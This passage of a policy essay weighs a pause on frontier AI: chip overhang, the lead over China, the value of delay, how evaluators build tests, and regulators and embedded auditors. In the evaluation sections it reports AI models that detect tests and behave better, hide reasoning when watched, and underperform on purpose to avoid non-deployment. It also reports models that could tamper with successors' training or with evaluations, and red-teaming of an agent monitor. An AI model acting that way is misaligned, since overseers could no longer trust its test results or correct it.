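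The second condition depends partly on how fast a company can get more chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* shows that larger amounts take longer to get. A company can rent a modest amount of computing power within days, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year. A company that stopped ordering during a pause would therefore need time to catch up.

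Companies would have good reason to keep buying chips during the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, because they would still earn money from every chip by serving customers. They could then use the whole stock for training on the day the pause ends. The project also warns that companies might produce training data in advance, and that their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Letting companies serve customers therefore makes the pause bearable for them but adds to the overhang. Limiting chips as well would cost them the revenue from new customers.

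Overhang can also shorten the time people have to respond to dangerous AI, which a single figure for net delay leaves out. Suppose AI would normally take twelve months to pass through the range of capabilities where it becomes dangerous. A six-month pause ends just before that range begins, and the stored chips let companies cross it in nine months. Dangerous AI starts to appear six months later, but people have three months less to study it and respond as it develops. This is roughly what felipecalerof fears from pausing too early. Such a pause also happens when there is less to learn, and it keeps people from finding out where the critical period lies.

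The AI Futures Project has a similar complaint about limiting research to a fixed share of computing power. Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak, but the project most wants time later, when capable systems could help with alignment and governance. It makes an important exception for cases where companies cannot protect their models from theft. Staying longer at a lower level of capability may then be safer, because thieves would get weaker models.

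### The limit set by rivals

A company that stops alone can delay the world's most capable AI only until its nearest rival catches up. If the rival is three months behind, the next dangerous capability arrives at most about three months late, however long the pause lasts. Commercial pressure makes it hard to use even those three months. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to competitors with better models. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

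If all American companies paused together, China's distance behind them would be the main limit on the time gained. Most estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of six and a half months on dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Epoch AI average of about seven months. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so the best open-weight models cannot be much further behind.

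Epoch measures the American lead from public release dates. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most, according to Profile. Mowshowitz thinks it is larger, especially if China had to advance the frontier alone. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, puts it at only two or three months. The estimates based on test results deserve more weight.

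All of these figures describe the gap while American companies keep advancing and Chinese companies can copy them. Chinese companies can also buy training materials cheaply a few months after they first appear. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated how much Chinese companies gain from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. By ChinaTalk's account, IFP started from the top American laboratories' advantage in computing power, which is roughly 16 to 1. Past experience suggests that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

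ChinaTalk expects that limiting American companies' computing power or methods would use up a good part of their lead but not all of it, because American restraint would slow China too. IFP's figures make this plausible. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. If that ratio holds, halving American companies' computing power would shorten their lead by about three months, which would leave half of it even on the most pessimistic reading of the seven-month gap. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about laboratories that keep building models but wait longer to release them. If distillation and similar techniques gain China six months, delaying each release by an extra six months would set Chinese companies back about as much as it does American customers. That would protect the lead, but capabilities inside the laboratories would grow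 just as fast.

How much time a pause gains depends largely on whether Chinese companies can still copy American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If the defences last, the American lead should grow even without a pause. But a pause would then slow China by less, because Chinese companies would already have lost most of the data they once copied. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold. Resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and a company can hide a model's reasoning more easily than the steps the model takes when writing code.

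### What a delay is worth in capability

A pause of a given length prevents more progress when AI is improving quickly. Progress is commonly measured by the length of task an AI system can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic said in "When AI Builds Itself" (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a full halt of six months prevents one and a half doublings, or a 2.8-fold increase (2 to the power of 1.5). Without the halt, an AI system that could do one-hour tasks at the start would be doing tasks of nearly three hours by the end.

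The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites a doubling time of seven months for software tasks from 2019 to 2025. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) still uses seven months for software, and uses five for cybersecurity. Over six months, that means a rise of about 1.8-fold for software and 2.3-fold for cybersecurity. If the doubling time fell to two months, the rise would be eightfold.

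This calculation should use the net delay, which excludes any time made up after the pause. If task length doubles every four months, the 2–3 days of net delay from a six-week pretraining delay correspond to a 1–2% difference in task length, and four weeks of net delay correspond to about 17%.

Task length is also a narrow measure. A reader commenting on Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* objects that success at coding tasks depends on how closely they resemble the training data, so how long they take humans reveals little. Even a perfect measure would not show how much preparation people could do during a delay.

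### How far to trust the modelled delays

The AI Futures Project's estimates depend most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and opinions on this have changed quickly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model did, in large part because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of such forecasts, had already called the group's best-known scenario, AI 2027, "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

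A year later, the evidence pointed the other way. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's main finding was that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If METR is right, waiting periods will gain more time than they would if AI were contributing little to research.

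Others doubt that the acceleration can continue for long. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if research cannot be divided among ever more AI workers. A laboratory may be able to run a million simulated researchers, but some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. This limit could slow an explosion in AI progress or, if tight enough, prevent one. The paper also allows that the limit might be overcome, for example if each simulated researcher becomes more intelligent. IFP takes a middle position, saying that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but that much less is known about how far it would speed up capabilities.

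Computing power might matter more than any of this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can do, because better algorithms depend on computing power too. Using OpenAI's projection of its own future computing power, the paper finds that AI able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability could arrive several years later than the current trend suggests. The paper describes its central assumption as contestable and its experimental evidence as limited. If the model is right, though, a lasting limit on chips would gain far more time than a waiting period.

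These disagreements make it hard to say what would deliver the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Lifland's estimates, a 60–90-day wait delays the automation of white-collar work by about 1.7 times its own length. If that ratio held for longer waits, which nobody has shown, gaining one year would take a wait of about seven months, and gaining two would take about fourteen. Seven months is a little less than the nine that the AI Futures Project suggests, but a fourteen-month wait would probably need China's agreement.

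## Building evaluations during a pause

Evaluators can do some of their work in weeks, so even a short net delay could help them. To test for a dangerous capability, people choose a harm, write tasks that represent it, measure how humans do on those tasks, get the model's best performance, decide what score counts as dangerous, and have someone else repeat the test. For these steps, evaluators mostly lack money, or access to models and companies' records. They also lack time, mainly because tests that took most of a year to make soon become too easy for new models.

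### How fast models outgrow a test

METR uses a suite of software tasks to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. The first version, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had 170 tasks. Ten months later, in January 2026, METR (2026) released a version with 228 tasks, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the new suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the strongest models could do almost all of the tasks.

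When few tasks are hard enough to challenge a model, the results become imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes (about 12 hours). Even that was an improvement, since the upper end had been about 21 hours with the old task suite.

METR's next update came in November 2026, again after about ten months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost sixfold in ten months, so METR would need tasks nearly six times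 as long in every round to keep up with the models. A full halt would let its staff finish a suite that still suited the models they were testing.

Newer tests have also quickly become too easy. *Think Fast* (June 2026) introduced a suite that measures how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. This matters for safety because a model that can plan without writing leaves less of its reasoning for people to check. *Think Fast* projected that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A follow-up by the same team, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used the suite to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later in 2026 and put its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate could not be more precise because Astra was close to the limit of what the suite could measure.

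Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks look too easy only because METR requires just 50% success. At 80% or 95%, the same tasks would still be hard enough. He is right, and raising the threshold is an easy way to keep an old test useful. But a higher threshold mostly measures whether someone could rely on the model at work, and a hacker who can try a hundred times doesn't need a model that succeeds 95% of the time.

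### Turning a harm into tasks

Some harms are easier to test for than others. Rodriguez (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that whether a model can find unknown security flaws in software used by billions of people is a yes-or-no question. Whether a model could take down a power grid is much harder to test, since nobody can let it try on a real one. Evaluators need specialists who know how such an attack would work, and some of that knowledge may be secret. For this work, access to those specialists is probably scarcer than time.

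Time is more useful for getting the tasks right. When METR revised its first suite, it dropped 15 of the 170 tasks and changed another 53, or 40% in total. Usually the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could score well without doing the intended work. Evaluators often notice such faults only after people and models have attempted a task. More money pays for more attempts, but someone still has to study the results, fix the task and run it again.

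Even a correctly built task can be a poor guide to what happens outside the test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of them automatically, none involves interacting with other AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten anyone's safety.

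Companies' records suggest that the problem is serious, but they don't support so sweeping a conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from Google and OpenAI on their own research. Naam finds that AI could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI with 80% success. The benchmark forecasts are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, so the OpenAI ratio is approximate. Still, OpenAI's models are improving at real work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of these tasks that they completed without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

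SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, has a similar weakness. METR found in March 2026 that a program's maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass the test.

These comparisons cover only software and AI research, so they do not show how much hacking tests differ from real hacking. The attack on Hugging Face showed that models can do real damage. Evaluators could use a pause to write messier, more realistic tasks, but they would need companies' records to learn how well the scores predict real results. OpenAI and Google chose to publish some of theirs, while Naam complains that Anthropic has released much less. For biological weapons, nobody can safely compare test scores with real results.

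### Timing people, and what it costs

Evaluators also need to know how hard each task is for people. METR has skilled people attempt its tasks without special preparation and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has succeeded at a task, METR uses the task creator's forecast. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. In the smaller suite before it, METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 long tasks.

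How much this matters depends on the rule that uses the results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data could therefore support a rule that responds when progress speeds up, but they provide much weaker support for a rule that stops a company at a time horizon of, say, 40 hours. Even the doubling time could be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

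The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. More accurate human timings alone would not fix this.

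They would be fairly cheap, however. If evaluators wanted 40 new tasks of 24 hours each, with three people attempting every task, they would need 40 × 24 × 3 = 2,880 skilled hours, which 20 people could work in under a month. This would cost $432,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled work in a different study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The table also shows what happens if some attempts yield no usable time, or if the tasks are much longer. The assumptions about attempts and task length are illustrative.

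| Suite of 40 tasks, three usable times for each | Skilled hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Time for 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour tasks, every attempt usable | 2,880 | $432,000 | 3.6 weeks |
| 24-hour tasks, 60% of attempts usable | 4,800 | $720,000 | 6 weeks |
| 160-hour tasks, every attempt usable | 19,200 | $2.9 million | 24 weeks |

These sums leave out writing and checking the tasks. If 40% of the tasks needed correcting, as in METR's revision, and people had to attempt the corrected ones again, the first row's total would grow by 1,152 hours, or about $173,000. Testing the models would add more. In the study that used the $150 rate, METR let each model spend up to $10,000 per run. At that limit, three runs on each of 40 tasks would cost $1.2 million per model, though many tasks should need far less because that study's tasks involved expensive training experiments.

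AI companies could easily afford this. TechRadar reports that OpenAI estimates the top 10% of its researchers by spending each use at least $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost as much as the first row within 19 days.

As tasks get longer, money alone stops being enough to speed up the work, because a month-long task takes a person a month whatever the pay. Evaluators could finish the third row in about a month by hiring 120 people instead of 20, but they would have to find that many people with the right skills and a month free.

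### Getting the model's best effort

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, because its tools are poor, or because it holds back. Evaluators can improve the tools if they have enough access to experiment. When METR ran the same tasks with its old and new testing software, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. Two of the five models compared did significantly better with the old software. METR thinks the old software may have drawn out slightly more of what those models could do.

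Companies can help by telling evaluators how they trained a model and what might distort the results. Before GPT-5's release, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

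That check may not work on later models. METR now says that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them and choose to behave better. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She adds that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly when a high score might keep them from being deployed.

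A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for evaluations of how it tends to behave than for evaluations of what it can do, because the model may behave well only because it is being tested. In an ability test, a success still proves that the model has the ability, though a failure proves little. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model, and closer monitoring of its reasoning, but it doesn't know whether sufficiently realistic simulations are feasible.

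A pause would give researchers more time to work on this with the same models. But they would still need to make a discovery, and, like alignment techniques, it might not work on models built after the pause.

### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Evaluators can measure an ability well and still disagree about whether it is too dangerous. Rodriguez notes that each company sets its own thresholds, can change them whenever it likes, and grades its own models. Anthropic has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In Mowshowitz's account of METR's investigation at Anthropic, METR's Ajeya Cotra says the company appears to have crossed it already. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should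 they be?* (2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies could share their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before (lower is better). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but says that perplexity measures only pretraining and that scores are hard to compare because companies process text differently. OpenAI's own figures also show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models are almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity would have missed nearly all of the company's progress in that time, most of which came from later stages of training.

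More time might help companies and governments negotiate a threshold, but it won't make them agree. They disagree partly about how much risk to accept, which no test can settle.

Before anyone acts on a threshold, someone else should repeat the test. In METR's study of AI research costs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at first seemed to have made some progress, but careful checking showed that the gains were random noise. Repeating a public test takes money, while repeating a private one requires access. McCandlish said that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's investigation was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, and outsiders could not repeat their work without similar access, even with much more time. Embedded evaluators or a state testing institute might get that access, but a pause alone would not provide it.

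### Whether evaluators need a pause

Evaluators already do much of this work while companies keep building new models. In 2025 METR tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for November also describes a test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Since then METR has released two updates to its task suite, and it is hiring heavily. Anyone who wants better measurements could give METR the $432,000 now.

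This is a good objection to pausing just to time more people or pay for more test runs. It also applies to pausing to give evaluators more access, since companies can grant that without stopping training. It is weaker for work that needs several rounds of testing and correction. METR wrote in its progress report on GPT-5 that extending its approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable. The people who would do that work also spend time on each new model. A pause would free some of that time, though companies could still release models they had already trained.

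AI might eventually make the tests itself, which would weaken the case for giving evaluators more time. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. If this continues, evaluators may soon get much more done in a month. They would still have to check the tests carefully, because a model might write a test that its successors could pass too easily. METR has begun studying how well AI systems can tamper with evaluations.

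A pause of several months could therefore help evaluators catch up, provided they had funding, staff and access when it started. If they had to arrange these first, they might spend most of the pause hiring people and negotiating with companies.

### Using tests to trigger a pause

Evaluations can also trigger a pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. They all hold back related research and restrict access to similar models already in use, which goes further than most pause proposals. The developer of the failed model isolates it, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only when the developers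 meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails its tests. Developers could take part voluntarily under public pressure, make an agreement with one another, or hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. Governments could also require participation by law. They suggest that the antitrust problem would be smaller if a third party, such as an auditor, told the other companies about a failure.

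Much of the work in this section would have to be ready before the scheme's first pause. Someone would have to make the tests. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of no established evaluations for exploiting software flaws or developing weapons, although testers had tried GPT-4 on some of these abilities. Developers would also need to agree on which models count as similar and set a threshold high enough to make pauses rare but low enough to catch every truly dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett call setting this threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme, and do not settle it. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the experts did not have to define "sufficiently".

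The participants would also need a rule for inconclusive results. Rodriguez says that Astra's testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A scheme that requires a pause only after a failed test would have allowed the release, unless the participants had agreed beforehand to treat an inconclusive result as a failure.

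## Building regulators, inspection and law during a pause

OpenAI was able to release Astra after inconclusive tests because the decision belonged to the company. To overrule the company, a public body would need a law that lets it act, staff who can judge the evidence, access to models and records, regular reports from the company, ways to check those reports, and penalties large enough to deter violations. These take very different amounts of time to build. A government can assemble a testing team in about a year, while a comprehensive law can take more than five.

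### How long governments have taken

Britain hired staff quickly. In April 2023 the government announced an AI taskforce with £100 million in funding. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which published its first test results the following May. The government needed no new law to recruit people and run tests, which saved a lot of time. But the institute had no legal power to demand a model, so it could test only what companies agreed to share.

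*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, gave most of its tasks to federal agencies and set deadlines for many of them. By July 2024 the agencies reported that they had finished on schedule all the actions due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The White House also reported that a recruitment drive for AI specialists had hired more than 200 people.

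This was the administration's own account of its work, and many of the actions were reports, guidelines and plans. Binding rules took longer. The order used a 1950 defence law to make developers report on their largest training runs, but the Commerce Department did not propose a permanent reporting rule until September 2024, and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. In June 2026, 17 months after ending the reporting requirement, he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts.

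States passed their own laws. California's legislature took up SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 took only twelve months, but legislators had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California needed almost two years. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, was introduced in March 2025 and takes effect in January 2027.

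The European Union took much longer and produced a much broader law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of system the original proposal had barely considered. Legislators who spend five years on an AI law should expect new systems to disrupt their work, but a pause would make that less likely.

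### What Europe did with extra time

The Act also regulates high-risk uses of AI. Most of these duties, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies kept developing AI, so this was not a pause, but it is a useful test of what officials do with more time.

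The main delay was in technical standards. The Act sets broad duties, such as managing risks and keeping people in control, and leaves much of the detail to standards. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original 2025 target. Their committees work by consensus, and for much of this subject they had no earlier standard to adapt. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several national governments were slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies had lobbied for a delay, but they also had a fair complaint that they could not follow standards that did not yet exist.

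The Commission first proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with the later dates as a backstop. Legislators preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but setting them doesn't make committees agree. By late 2026 only a few months of the extension had passed, too few to show whether the standards and the authorities will be ready. The delays before the extension are more informative, because officials had a law and a deadline and still ran late, mostly on work that needed many parties to agree.

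The European postponement cost companies nothing, so they had little reason to hurry the committees. During a pause on scaling, developers would lose money every month. They would want the preparations to finish quickly, or the pause to end before the preparations were complete, which would be cheaper.

Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that statutory deadlines speed up rule-making by American federal agencies only modestly, and that agencies with a deadline were more likely to skip the usual public comment before issuing a rule. The deadlines in the 2023 executive order have a better record than this would suggest, probably because a president can tell an agency to write a report and the agency can write it alone. A deadline should therefore work best on tasks that one body controls, such as hiring inspectors or publishing a draft, though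 even then it may draw staff away from work that has no deadline.

### The proposals a pause could turn into law

Amodei's five principles are more detailed than what other large AI companies have proposed, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He calls them an early outline. A bill based on them would need definitions, an agency and penalties.

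1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes.
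4. A waiting period would limit how soon a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Companies can begin the assessments and admit evaluators voluntarily, and some have. The other three principles need a public body that can refuse permission. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is immature. He favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research in place of the fifth principle. A cap would be more practical for a new agency because it is probably easier to train people to audit computing power than to judge whether a model is safe.

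Mowshowitz worries most about the risk reports, because he does not know how to specify one that xAI or Meta could not game if they wanted to. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own policy as well. Independent audits would help only if somebody decides what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough. That takes expert staff, so a reporting law may produce little more than paperwork unless an agency sets and applies those standards.

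Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, companies that complied could still be sued for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. This approach would also mean that California's law could stay in force while Congress debated a federal one. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

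Hassabis's standards body would be simpler to set up. It would have each new model for 30 days before launch, which is enough time to run prepared tests but probably not to investigate something unexpected. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks. A review just before launch also comes too late for anything that happens while staff are using the model internally. But during a pause, a standards body could practise on existing models, as Britain's institute did when it started, without having to keep up with new ones.

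The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took effect fastest because it has no legal force. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major laboratories signed it in September 2026 and committed their companies to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public. The accord has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited its commitment to independent assessments when it let in outside assessors in November. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of such promises could endanger the public.

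Existing law can supply some of the penalties. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. California did not wait for new legislation to file the case, though a judgment could take years.

### Evaluators inside the companies

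Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor's training. And many risks depend on company procedures that no test of the finished model can reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model.

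Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If the company's backers match the salaries, the evaluators are no longer independent. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

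Bank supervision partly answers his question about pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, charges the banks fees but hires the examiners itself. AI companies could fund inspectors in the same way, but this would require a law, and the voluntary schemes have no equivalent.

#### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or the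 company's practices. Earlier in the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought much more control over what evaluators published.

Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. The company is setting up three levels, and evaluators at the lowest investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts at that level. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group.

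The arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this last arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

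Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

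#### Whether this keeps the promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired after he had worked with the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, said Altman had overpromised and that the company wants to "quietly walk back" the promise. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen these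 relationships.

The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, because employees learn a great deal from conversations nobody approved and messages nobody selected. Still, a small team with limited access can find real problems. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

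A small team may not find enough. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. They would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, while large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice. In his experience, two auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to reach and learn little about the rest.

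A pause would help evaluators get through the reading. If capabilities double about every four months, the models Apollo's evaluators began with will be a generation out of date by the time they finish their pilot. Six people could cover more of a company if its models stopped changing. They would still need a legal right of access or the company's permission to read its Slack.

### What states would have to check

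A government can require its own companies to admit inspectors, but an agreement with China would have to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty for this situation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants superintelligence halted for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

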